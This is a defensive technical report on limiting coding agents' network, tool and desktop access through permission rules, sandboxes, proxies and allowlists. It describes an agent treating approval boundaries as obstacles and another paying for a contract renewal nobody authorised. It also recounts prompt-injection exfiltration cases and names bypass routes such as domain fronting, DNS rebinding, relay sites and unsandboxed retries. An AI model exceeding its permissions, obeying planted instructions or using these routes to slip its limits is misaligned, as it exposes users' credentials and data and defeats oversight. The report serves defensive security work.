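# Restricting Network Access, External Tools and Computer Use in Coding Agents

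## What can a coding agent reach, and what would least privilege mean for it?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop, choosing actions that a surrounding program, called the harness, carries out. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. The harness also provides the tools for those actions and applies the user's permissions. Unlike a chat assistant, whose code a programmer has to copy into place, an agent edits files and runs tests itself. It can often also search the web, act in the user's online accounts, or operate a desktop application. These abilities carry different risks, and a task rarely needs all of them. A gate is a control that determines whether an agent may use a capability, and on which targets.

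### One request through the loop

Suppose a developer types "fix the failing test". Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces an almost identical request. The harness sends the model the request, some standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and its inputs. Here it names the shell tool and the command `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. A process on the machine runs the command, and the harness returns the output, which shows three failures, to the model. The model then requests the source file and the test file, followed by an edit to the source file and another test run. All three tests pass. The model's next reply contains no tool call, so the loop ends after four turns.

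The harness checks each of those calls before running it. Claude Code first runs hooks, which are the user's own scripts and can block a call outright. Anthropic specifies that Claude Code's deny and ask rules still apply when a hook has approved the call. The loop continues after a refusal. The model receives a rejection message instead of the result, and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. If the harness blocks one call but allows another with the same effect, the model may therefore use the allowed one instead.

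The model only produces text, and other processes do the reading, writing and connecting, so a harness can enforce a limit whatever the model produces. According to Anthropic, Claude Code enforces permission rules in the harness, while instructions in a prompt or a project file only shape what the model attempts. The way tool output returns to the model is more of a concern. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the Codex harness appends each tool's output to the prompt and queries the model again. Error messages, code comments and web pages all reach the model this way, alongside the user's request.

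### The capabilities

A coding agent's file tools read, search, create and edit files. Its shell tool can run any command the user could, including build tools, version control, package managers and system utilities, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The agent can reach the network through commands, for instance to download a package, and through built-in web tools that search for pages or fetch them. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of May 2026, commands in Codex have no network access by default, while its search tool uses an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains.

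An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for describing and calling tools. It can run locally or remotely and give the agent access to anything from a weather service to a company database. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. An app connector lets the agent act in a user's account on an online service, usually after the user signs in. A plugin is an installable package that can add several things at once, such as instructions, scripts and MCP servers.

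Browser use and computer use let the agent work through interfaces built for people. With browser use, it can read and operate web pages. Codex can do this in its app's built-in browser or in the user's Chrome, and OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* reserves Chrome for tasks that need the user's signed-in accounts, such as Gmail or Salesforce. With computer use, the agent can see the screen and control desktop applications by mouse and keyboard. If an application has its own plugin or MCP server, OpenAI's *Computer Use* recommends using it for data access and repeatable operations. As Anthropic described it in May 2026, Claude Code's computer use runs on the user's actual desktop, with a permission prompt for each application.

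These capabilities also differ in how easily a user can undo a mistake. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before its file tools edit it, so the user can restore the earlier version. No such copy exists for a remote database, a deployment or a sent message.

### Least privilege

Fixing the test required the file tools and the shell, and might have required the network if a package had been missing. It did not require a mail account, a browser or control of the desktop, so under the principle of least privilege the agent should not have had them. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) includes this principle among its rules for designing secure systems. Each program and each user should operate with the fewest privileges needed for the job. This limits the damage from an accident, an error or an attack, without the designer having to predict which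 will occur.

Least privilege, applied strictly to the example, would give the agent read access to two files, write access to one, and permission to run one command. Actual defaults allow much more. Anthropic noted in October 2026 that even with Claude Code's sandbox on, shell commands can by default read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. The readable files include ones that hold credentials, such as the developer's cloud keys, which the agent doesn't need to fix a bug in a login module.

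Nobody knows in advance exactly which permissions a coding task will need, so it is hard to grant an agent only those. The model in the example learned what was wrong by running the tests and reading the code. If the cause had been an outdated dependency, it would have needed access to a different file and to the network. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, contrast agents with phone apps. A phone app's developer builds it for a fixed set of tasks and chooses its permissions from a set that the operating system defines, and an analyst can inspect the code to see whether it needs them. An agent has no fixed program to inspect, and its task comes from a request in ordinary language that is often incomplete and can change.

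Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent that has to post a comment on one issue in GitLab, a site where teams host code and track problems. The right policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent should lose its write access. Wiping the agent's memory and deriving a new policy would be secure, but the agent would lose what it has learned. If it keeps its memory, the inputs used to derive the new policy include untrusted text from the web page. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as an open research problem. They also point to an ongoing trade-off between restricting access and performance, since wider access tends to help the agent do the task.

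The other difficulty is authority, because an agent on a developer's machine usually runs under the developer's account, with the developer's files, saved credentials and open sessions. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and so as the unit of accountability. The developer and the agent share one principal, so ordinary file permissions apply equally to both.

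A coarser version of least privilege is still practical. A developer can seldom list everything a repair will need, but usually knows that it won't need the company's customer database. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes named profiles for Codex, still in beta, that combine rules on which files local commands can read or write with rules on which network destinations they can reach. A profile for offline bug fixing would allow more than the ideal policy but far less than the user's full authority.

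### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An agent is worth attacking because it runs with the user's authority. Prompt injection is text the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user. The text can be in a code comment, an issue, a web page or a tool description.

An agent has to act on some instructions that don't come from its user. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that tool documentation is meant to change an agent's behaviour, and an agent summarizing one issue may properly read another that the first depends on. Helpful direction differs from an attack in where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Web browsers face a similar problem with third-party scripts, which they handle by checking the source and sandboxing the code. Agents have no equally dependable way to establish the source of an instruction. Training a model to resist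 injection helps, but the protection is statistical. A monitor that correctly refuses 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and an attacker can search for those failures.

A successful injection is a case of the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone else. A stranger who files an issue on a public project cannot read the developer's disk or push code to the project, but the agent that reads the issue may be able to do both. If the agent follows the stranger's text, checks on its credentials will pass because the credentials are genuine. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection in these terms, as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority. They argue that a valid credential proves very little, and that the check has to establish whether the right person authorized this particular action within the scope of the task.

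### An attacker, an error or an overreach

Tool misuse is harmful use of a tool that the agent has permission to call. It can result from an outside attack, usually through prompt injection, or from honest error. *Claude Code Sandboxing* (Wullman, 2026) retells a Reddit post of 8 December 2025 in which a developer had asked Claude Code to organize the packages in an old repository. The agent suggested a cleanup command that included a wrong path, the developer approved it, and the command deleted the developer's home directory along with its other targets. The story is second-hand and rests on a single post, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

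An agent can also exceed its instructions while pursuing the user's own goal, by taking a step the user never approved. OpenAI optimizes the main Codex agent to finish the user's task, and acknowledges that this pressure may lead the agent to treat an approval boundary "as just another obstacle to overcome".

A defence against one cause can be useless against another. Screening web pages for hostile text does nothing about a mistyped path, and a more careful prompt may prevent errors but offers little protection against an attacker's planted instruction. Limits on access can help with all three causes because they apply to an action regardless of what led to it.

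### Removing a tool, limiting it, or asking first

As of October 2026, Claude Code's rules can restrict tools at three levels. A deny rule that names a whole tool removes it from the tools available to the model. A deny rule with a pattern keeps the tool but blocks matching calls, such as commands that delete files. An ask rule holds the call for approval. The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. A deny rule covering a cloud provider's entire command-line program therefore blocks even a harmless subcommand that a narrower rule allows.

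In Anthropic's kit for building agents on Claude Code, `allowed_tools` lists the tools an agent can use without asking permission. Tools missing from the list are still available but require permission, so the setting isn't a strict allowlist, which would refuse everything not listed. To remove a tool, a developer has to add it to `disallowed_tools`.

Approval requests also no longer always go to a person. Since version 2.1.283, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal start by default in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. As of May 2026, Codex sends approval requests to the user unless the user opts for a reviewing agent. Users also pay less attention to prompts as they see more of them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Removing access suits anything a task will never need, which leaves prompts for actions that are rare and hard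 to undo.

### Permission rules and sandboxes

A permission rule decides whether a call is made. A sandbox, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, limits which files and network addresses a process can reach once it is running. For example, a rule that allows `npm test` approves only the command text, but the command runs whatever code the project's test script contains, including code the agent wrote a minute earlier. A sandbox restricts that code and every process it starts. Rules that match command text can also miss the same program when it is called in another form, and Anthropic advises against treating them as a security boundary around a program.

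Rules do cover more than sandboxes. Claude Code's rules apply to nearly every tool, whereas its sandbox covers only shell commands, not the file tools, local MCP servers or hooks. The Codex sandbox likewise does not cover tools from MCP servers, which Bolin describes as responsible for their own guardrails. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, as of June 2026, Codex applies its sandbox in the default permissions mode, while Claude Code's was off by default in October 2026. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, commands run without it unless the user sets `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true.

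The two controls can also interact unexpectedly. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model may try to run it again outside the sandbox, and an allow rule that matches the command approves the retry without a prompt. A developer who allowed `npm test` expecting it to run in the sandbox has therefore also allowed it to run outside. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns off these retries.

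A coding agent can reach the same files through its file tools or through shell commands, and the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code warns that a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. Anthropic considers the shell sandbox alone insufficient for fully unattended runs. Running the whole harness inside a container or virtual machine puts its file tools, commands and local servers behind one boundary. That boundary does not limit what an app connector can do in an online account, because those actions take place on the service's own machines.

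## Why is one gate not enough?

An agent can leak a password by running a shell command, by posting a comment through an issue-tracker connector, or by typing into a web page. A different process performs each action, and a different credential authorizes it. A gate controls only the actions that pass through it, so a rule on shell commands doesn't stop the comment, which the issue tracker's servers publish under the user's account.

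### Where each capability runs

The table draws on product documentation as it stood between May and November 2026, mainly Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The last column lists one gate that does not cover the capability, though a user might expect it to.

| Capability | Where it executes | Whose authority it uses | What enforces its limits | A gate that does not cover it |
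| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Shell commands | Processes on the user's machine | The user's operating-system account | The shell sandbox and permission rules | Codex's web search setting |
| Built-in file tools | Inside the harness (Claude Code) | The user's operating-system account | Permission rules for paths | The shell sandbox's `denyRead` list |
| Built-in web tools | Inside the harness (Claude Code's WebFetch), or against OpenAI's stored index (Codex's default search) | The harness's own connection | Permission rules for domains, or Codex's `web_search` setting | The shell sandbox's list of allowed domains |
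| Local MCP server | A separate process on the user's machine | The user's full access, plus any token in the server's configuration | Approval of its tool calls, and the server's own checks | The shell sandbox |
| Remote MCP server | The operator's machines | A token or sign-in for that server | Approval of its tool calls, and the operator's own checks | The shell sandbox |
| App connector | The online service's machines | The user's account on that service | The permissions granted at sign-in, the service's rules, and approval of some calls | A virtual machine around the harness |
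| Plugin hooks and monitors | Separate processes on the user's machine | The user's full access | The choice to install and enable the plugin | The shell sandbox |
| Browser use | The Codex app's browser or the user's Chrome | Any account signed in to that browser | Browser settings and approvals, and each website's rules | Network rules for shell commands |
| Computer use | The user's actual desktop | The user's desktop session and the accounts open in it | Operating-system permissions and approval for each application | The shell sandbox |

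Some of Claude Code's sandbox settings restrict sandboxed commands but not the built-in tools. The `allowedDomains` list limits the hosts that sandboxed commands can contact, but according to Anthropic it does not apply to WebFetch, the built-in tool that retrieves web pages. `denyRead` stops sandboxed commands from reading a file, but the Read tool can still open it. A deny rule on the Read tool blocks both, because Claude Code also uses that rule when building the sandbox. Traffic monitoring also requires more than one setting, since *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem*, by the access-control vendor Formal, notes that Claude Code has one proxy setting for its own process and an independent one for shell commands.

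Codex has separate settings for web search and for commands' network access. An agent whose commands are offline can therefore still search, and OpenAI advises users to treat even results from its stored index as untrusted. Setting `web_search` to `"disabled"` removes the search tool but doesn't change whether commands can reach the network. But if the user gives Codex full access, search switches by default from the stored index to live results.

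An older note in the Codex repository, *Update README.md (#2564)*, says that calls to trusted MCP servers intentionally run outside the shell sandbox. It explains that users explicitly configure these servers and that the servers often need to reach outside services. Confining a local server takes a separate step. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, still in beta, can run a single server under the same kind of operating-system limits as the shell sandbox.

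A connection to a remote server may not start on the user's side. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* explains that, for agents on OpenAI's platform, some MCP connections start in the customer's environment and others from OpenAI's service. A firewall around the customer's environment does not affect connections from OpenAI's service.

Computer use in Codex involves three controls. macOS permissions let Codex see and operate applications, app approvals determine which applications it can use, and the sandbox still governs shell commands. OpenAI also prevents Codex from operating terminal applications through the desktop, since doing so could bypass its security policies. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* lists the in-app browser, Browser Use and Computer Use as three separate settings for administrators.

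A gap in one gate can also make another ineffective. Anthropic warns that a compromised agent could send out SSH keys, the files a developer uses to log in to other machines, if its network access isn't limited, and could alter system files to gain network access if its file access isn't limited. Claude Code's sandbox therefore stops commands from writing to Claude Code's own configuration, including the file that lists a project's MCP servers, because a command could otherwise add a server that runs outside the sandbox.

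### The lethal trifecta

Capabilities that are acceptable separately can be dangerous together. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving an agent three things at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker's instructions in the untrusted content can lead the agent to read the private data and send it out.

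A single tool server can give an agent untrusted content, private data and a way to send that data out. In a case Willison describes, GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file, and the user's private repositories. It could also create pull requests (proposed code changes), which could expose the private data. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses the same server to show how much unneeded access an agent can hold. A broad access token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. Summarizing the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would have prevented the attack Willison describes, but the agent would need more access if the user's next task were fixing a failing build.

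Parkinson and colleagues describe the trifecta as a property of an agent's combined capabilities, which can't be seen in any single call. Reading an issue, reading a file and opening a pull request are all ordinary steps in a coding task, so a gate that judges each call separately could approve all three.

The three parts can also come from different capabilities. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a 2025 demonstration in which the security company PromptArmor attacked Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Hidden text in an online integration guide led the agent to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace. The agent then sent them out by having a browser subagent, a helper agent that operates a browser, open a malicious site. Restricting only the network access of shell commands would not have prevented this.

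Willison reports that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route data could leave by. Users who combine tools from several sources don't get this protection, because no single vendor controls the combination. Willison advises them to avoid the trifecta altogether, which is difficult because even loading an image or offering the user a link to click can send data out.

The trifecta describes data theft, so it leaves out harm that involves no disclosure. An injected instruction to delete a project's files needs neither private data nor a way to send anything out. Some harm does not need an attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to pay for a renewal so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody authorized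 it to commit the company to a contract.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers some of the harm that it omits. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta holds, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
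- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

The main addition is "change state", so an agent that reads issues written by strangers and can write to a production database has all three properties, even if it cannot send anything out. If a task needs all three in one session, Meta requires human approval or another reliable form of supervision.

One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can access and change production systems. Its developers filter everything the agent reads by author to keep out untrustworthy input, and people review what the filter wrongly blocks. Filtering by author suits a company's own code better than an open-source project, where much of what an agent needs to read comes from strangers.

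Parkinson and colleagues propose turning the rule into a price on access, but they have not tested the idea. An agent pays for extra authority from a budget, and the price rises as it approaches a forbidden combination. They multiply the price by *s* = 1/(1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already has. The multiplier *s* is 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties and 3 when it has two. The system refuses any request that would add the third.

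Parkinson and colleagues' proposal is stricter than Meta's rule about when an agent counts as having a property. Meta would let an agent research a problem on the open internet and then gain access to internal systems, provided it loses the ability to communicate at that point. Parkinson and colleagues' system would refuse that switch. It keeps a property attached to the session even after the agent gives up the access that brought it, because what the agent has read remains in its context. Meta's version permits more useful work, but its safety depends on every communication channel being closed.

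Meta acknowledges that the rule does not address agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege. An agent that reads only trusted text can satisfy the rule and still delete the wrong production table. Whether an agent satisfies the rule also depends on what the developer counts as sensitive. If the project folder does not count, an agent that reads public issues and can delete that folder has only two of the properties.

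Human approval is also a weak point, since users may confirm a warning without reading it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, though that figure does not show how many they should have refused.

### Counting the routes

Suppose an agent can read a file that contains a secret. It also has network access from the shell, a remote documentation server, an issue-tracker connector and a browser. Any of the four can bring in text that an attacker wrote:

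- The shell can download a package and upload a file.
- The documentation server returns pages and receives the agent's search queries.
- The connector can read issues and post comments.
- The browser can load pages and submit forms.

Hostile text from any source can direct the agent to any exit, so the number of routes is the number of sources times the number of exits. The table shows four restrictions applied in order.

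| Restriction | Sources left | Exits left | Routes |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | Shell network, documentation server, connector, browser | Shell network, documentation server, connector, browser | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Turn the browser off | Shell network, documentation server, connector | Shell network, documentation server, connector | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Stop the connector from writing | Shell network, documentation server, connector | Shell network, documentation server | 3 × 2 = 6 |
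| Turn the shell's network access off | Documentation server, connector | Documentation server | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Remove the documentation server | Connector | None | 1 × 0 = 0 |

Turning off any one of the four capabilities alone leaves nine routes. After all four restrictions, the agent can still read both the secret and a hostile issue, but it cannot send the secret out. It could still damage local files, which this count does not cover.

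Cutting the number of routes from 16 to two does not make theft eight times less likely, because an attacker needs only one working route, and some routes are much easier to use than others.

The count is also correct only if an attacker cannot see the connector's read queries. A connector that cannot write still sends search terms to the issue tracker, and those terms could contain the secret. If an attacker could see them, the connector would remain an exit, leaving four routes after the third restriction and one at the end. The count does not depend on the same condition for the documentation server, because its operator, or someone who has broken into it, might read the queries.

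Blocking every way of reading the secret file would close all 16 routes to that secret at once. In Claude Code, `denyRead` alone does not block every way of reading the file. Such a block works well for a cloud key that the task doesn't need, but not for confidential source code that the agent has been asked to repair.

Limiting where an agent can send data protects against more attacks than limiting which outside content it reads, because hostile text can also come through the user. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but it also asked Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran it 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The test used a single prompt, so it does not give a general success rate.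 Screening web pages and issues would not have helped, because the user had pasted in the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on outgoing connections and file access are effective in this situation.

### Would one strong virtual machine be enough?

One objection is that a developer could avoid most of these separate gates by running the whole agent in a virtual machine. The machine has its own operating-system kernel, and the agent inside can access only the folders that the user shares with it.

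Anthropic's experience gives this objection some support. The first version of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine. The agent could see the user's chosen workspace and a configuration folder, but the user's credentials stayed outside the machine. In Claude Code, the harness can exempt a command from the agent's limits, but no process outside Cowork's virtual machine could do so. Across its products, Anthropic found that standard isolation software had been dependable and that the part that failed was a proxy it had built itself.

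However, the virtual machine does not protect the user's online accounts. Anthropic says Cowork's design confines possible damage to the workspace only "until the user adds connectors". If a connector lets an agent delete tickets, the agent can still delete them no matter how well the virtual machine isolates it.

Data can also leave through a connection that the machine has to allow. Cowork needed to reach Anthropic's own service to function. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the workspace could make Claude upload other files through that connection to an attacker's Anthropic account. The virtual machine worked as designed. Anthropic fixed the problem by adding a separate gate that checked whose account each request used.

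Any credentials inside the machine are exposed too. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project can send out anything available there, including Codex's own credentials. OpenAI recommends keeping credentials for other companies' services outside the agent's environment and having a separate program add them to approved requests. The agent then cannot copy the credential, but it can still make harmful requests that the credential permits. A credential with narrower permissions limits those requests. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's cloud sessions, the user's GitHub token stays outside the sandbox and the agent receives credentials with limited scope.

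Products also move some capabilities out of the machine. Anthropic later moved Cowork's local MCP servers out because they were hard to audit inside it and some had to work with databases or other programs on the user's computer. It also moved out the agent's main loop, so that the whole product would not become unusable if the machine failed to start. The code that the agent runs stayed inside, where the limits on files and network access still apply.

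A virtual machine with no connectors, credentials or outgoing connections would prevent nearly all of this, but a developer would have to close the other gates to create one. Even then, the agent could damage any shared folder it can write to. Cowork controls folder access separately, with options for read-only access, full read and write access, or writing without deletion.

Some limits work better at the service than around the agent. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, and gives the example of a coding agent that fixes a bug in a private repository. The agent may open a draft pull request but not merge it, and the repository's own policies block unsafe changes. If those policies bind every account the agent can use, they apply whether the request comes from a shell command, a connector or a browser. They protect only that repository, so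 the developer's mail and cloud accounts need their own limits.

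## How is network access restricted, and what still gets out?

Egress means data or connections leaving the environment where an agent works. Coding agents often need some egress, for example to download a package, so many harnesses can filter outgoing connections instead of blocking them all. The usual filter is an allowlist of permitted sites. An allowlist stops an agent from connecting to an attacker's own server, but it is much weaker when the attacker can use a site on the list.

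### The path of an outgoing request

Suppose an agent runs `npm install` inside Claude Code's sandbox to download a project's packages. As Anthropic described the design in May 2026, the request goes through these steps:

1. The operating system blocks any direct connection from the command to the internet. Claude Code uses Seatbelt for this on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux.
2. The command sends its request to a proxy, a program that makes connections for other programs. The proxy runs outside the sandbox.
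3. The proxy compares the hostname in the request, here that of the npm package registry, with the lists of allowed and denied domains.
4. If the hostname is on the allowed list, the proxy connects to the registry and relays the data. If the hostname is new, Claude Code asks the user, who can refuse, allow it once or allow it permanently.

The operating system blocks direct connections from inside the sandbox, so programs must use the proxy to reach the network. Programs are normally directed to a proxy by a setting, and without the block, malicious code could ignore that setting and connect directly.

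If a developer permanently allows a file-sharing site for one download, the agent can still reach it a month later on an unrelated task. Unless someone removes old entries, the list of allowed sites gradually grants more access than the agent needs. Administrators can have requests for unlisted sites refused automatically instead of asking the developer to approve them. The proxy handles only traffic from shell commands, so the agent's other tools need their own limits.

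### Two network settings in Codex

Codex has one setting for whether commands get network access and another, `network_proxy`, for whether a proxy filters that access. OpenAI lists three combinations, as of May 2026:

| Network access for commands | Network proxy | Result |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Off | On | Commands stay offline, and the proxy setting does nothing |
| On | Off | Commands can connect directly to any outside address |
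| On | On | Commands can reach only the destinations that the rules permit |

The network access and proxy settings are both off by default, which keeps commands offline. A developer can easily give every command unrestricted internet access by accident, for example by turning on network access to install one package without knowing about the proxy setting. If both settings are on but there are no domain rules, the proxy blocks all outside destinations until the developer adds rules to allow them.

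### Which hostnames a rule covers

What a rule permits depends on small differences in how a developer writes it. The table shows which hosts each form of allow rule covers in Codex.

| Allow rule | `example.com` | `api.example.com` | Other public hosts |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| `example.com` | Yes | No | No |
| `*.example.com` | No | Yes | No |
| `**.example.com` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `*` | Yes | Yes | Yes |

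A deny rule always overrides an allow rule. If a company allows `**.example.com` and denies `uploads.example.com`, commands can reach every part of the site except the upload server. Claude Code's `deniedDomains` setting likewise overrides a broader wildcard in `allowedDomains`.

A global `*` in the allowlist permits every domain except those blocked by a deny rule. An attacker can then register a new domain that no deny rule covers. OpenAI recommends narrower rules where possible. Even a narrow wildcard can cover more than it appears to. Some hosting services give each customer a subdomain, so a wildcard for such a service allows access to every customer's site, including one set up by an attacker.

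### Private addresses and DNS rebinding

A command on a developer's machine may be able to reach services that an outsider can't, such as a local test database or an internal company site. Owners often protect these services lightly because they assume no outsider can connect. Codex's proxy therefore blocks connections to the machine itself, private networks and link-local addresses, which work only on the immediate network. Many cloud providers use a link-local address for the service that gives a virtual machine its credentials.

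If a command needs one local target, the user can add a rule for its exact address or for `localhost`. Wildcard rules, even `*`, leave local destinations blocked. Setting `allow_local_binding` to true allows broader access to local and private addresses, and OpenAI advises doing this only when the user intends that access.

Programs on one machine can also communicate through Unix sockets, which have file paths instead of network addresses. Codex's proxy blocks these unless the user allows them. Anthropic warns that letting a sandboxed command use the socket that controls Docker, a common tool for running containers, effectively gives it access to the host system.

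An attacker can also give a private address a public-looking name, because DNS, the system that translates hostnames into network addresses, returns whatever address the domain's owner chooses. Before permitting a hostname, Codex looks up its address and blocks the request if the address isn't public, even when the hostname is on the allowlist. It also blocks the request if the lookup fails or times out.

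DNS rebinding exploits the time between the proxy's check of a domain's address and the connection itself. The attacker's domain returns a harmless public address when the proxy checks it and a private address when the connection opens. OpenAI describes its check as a best effort that reduces this risk without eliminating it. Complete protection would require the connection to use the exact address the proxy checked. For users who expect hostile DNS, OpenAI recommends adding controls at a lower layer. A firewall that blocks private addresses, regardless of the domain name used to reach them, could serve this purpose.

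The attack also needs a hostname that the rules permit. An attacker can use any domain if the rules contain a global `*`, but would have to control the DNS records of a listed site if they permit only a short list of well-known ones.

### Installing online, working offline

Coding agents need much of their network access at the start of a task, to install the project's packages. Codex's cloud version, which works in containers on OpenAI's machines, runs setup scripts first, with full internet access. It then removes any secrets that the user configured for the environment and starts the agent offline by default, so both restrictions are in place before the model can read a hostile comment in the code.

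The design protects against a misled model, but the setup phase is still exposed to compromised packages. Many packages run code during installation, when the secrets are available and the network is open, so a malicious one could send the secrets out. A setup script could also copy a secret into a project file, where the agent could read it.

An agent may discover partway through a task that it needs another package. The user can add the package to the setup script and start again, or allow network access while the agent works. For the second option, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes three starting points: an empty allowlist, a preset list of common package sources, and unrestricted access. In May 2026 the preset contained about 70 domains, far more than a typical project needs. Besides package registries, it included github.com, gitlab.com, google.com and azure.com.

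### Limits on what a request can do

Every web request has a method, such as GET, which retrieves something, or POST, which usually sends data. Codex's cloud version can limit the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally only retrieve information, and block methods such as POST, PUT and DELETE.

OpenAI illustrates the danger with a GitHub issue that appears to report a bug. Its description includes a request for the agent to run a command and return the output. The command sends details of the latest commit to an outside server. The limit on HTTP methods would block it because it uses POST.

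A GET request can carry data too, because its URL can contain any text, including a secret, and whoever runs the site can read it. Restricting HTTP methods therefore adds little protection against theft if an agent can reach any site. It adds much more if the agent can reach only a short list of sites whose operators the user trusts, because an attacker can't easily read those operators' logs.

### Cached and live search

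By default, Codex searches OpenAI's cached index, so the agent never contacts the websites themselves and their owners receive nothing from it. In live mode, Codex fetches current pages, and the agent can send data to a site's owner by including it in the page address. An attacker who has planted instructions elsewhere could use this to collect a secret even if the shell has no network access.

Cached mode also reduces exposure to prompt injection, although the index may contain an attacker's page. Its main drawback is that results can be out of date. If a library released that morning breaks a developer's build, the index may have nothing useful about it. The developer can then turn on live search for one session with `--search`.

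### What an allowlist misses

A hostname shows which site a request is going to, but not what the request will do there. An agent may need github.com to download a library, yet anyone with an account there can create a repository and upload files to it. Anthropic warns that allowing such broad domains can let stolen data out. Public package registries pose a similar problem because outside developers can publish new packages to them.

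Some sites, such as translation and web-archiving services, fetch other pages at a visitor's request. If one of these is on the allowlist, the agent can use it as a relay to sites that aren't. Only the connection to the relay passes through the proxy.

A sandboxed program may also give the proxy a false hostname. Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. Claude Code's built-in proxy does not decrypt it and relies on the hostname the program supplies. Large hosting networks serve many sites from the same machines, so a program can name a permitted site to the proxy and then request a different one inside the encrypted connection. The proxy cannot detect this technique, called domain fronting, but it works only where the hosting network tolerates the mismatch.

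### Theft through a permitted domain

Files can get out even when the allowlist works correctly, as Claude Cowork's upload flaw, described earlier, shows. The malicious file in the workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a credential for using Anthropic's service. According to Anthropic, Claude used that key to upload the user's other files, and the proxy allowed the request because api.anthropic.com was on the allowlist.

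Requiring a login for uploads would not have helped, because the attacker supplied the login. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but concluded that it was better to treat each entry as a "capability grant". Adding a domain lets the agent use every function on it, including ones the user has never heard of. It is therefore useful to check what a stranger with an account on a domain could receive there before adding it.

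Anthropic added another proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to its service. It passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so the attacker's key no longer works. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere and so act as a relay. Anthropic placed this check inside the machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

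The fix works well because only one account is legitimate. On GitHub, a developer may work with dozens of repositories under several accounts, and a similar check would require knowing which of them the current task involves.

### Narrower lists, TLS inspection and credentials outside the sandbox

The simplest remedy is a shorter list of more specific hostnames, such as the download server of one package registry instead of a company's whole domain. But a list of hostnames can't allow one GitHub repository and block another, because every repository shares the name github.com and the part of the address that identifies the repository is inside the encrypted request.

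To filter on the encrypted part of a request, a proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which is called TLS inspection. Claude Code lets users replace its built-in proxy with their own, and Anthropic recommends one that inspects TLS for anyone who needs stronger guarantees. The user has to install the proxy's certificate inside the sandbox so that programs there will trust the proxy. The proxy can then log every request and apply finer rules, such as allowing downloads from one repository and refusing all uploads. It can also detect domain fronting, because it sees both the hostname used to open the connection and the one inside the encrypted request.

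A proxy that inspects traffic can read every password and token that passes through it, which makes it an attractive target, and somebody has to write and maintain the rules for each service. The proxy also can't detect every secret, because a program can disguise data before sending it.

Keeping credentials outside the sandbox, as Cowork does, protects them even if a route out remains open. For each session, Cowork's virtual machine gets only a token with reduced permissions, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's login. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in small virtual machines, uses a proxy on the host computer. *Docker Sandboxes Kits* (Bisi, 2026) describes setting up an agent so that this proxy adds the API key to the agent's requests and the agent never sees the key.

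### Default-deny designs compared

Several tools run an unmodified coding agent inside limits that its harness does not control. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), published by the Swiss security company Kudelski Security on 23 November 2026, compares four of them: nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. The tools differ in where they place the boundary. nono restricts the agent's process through Landlock, a security feature of the Linux kernel, while Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox use small virtual machines.

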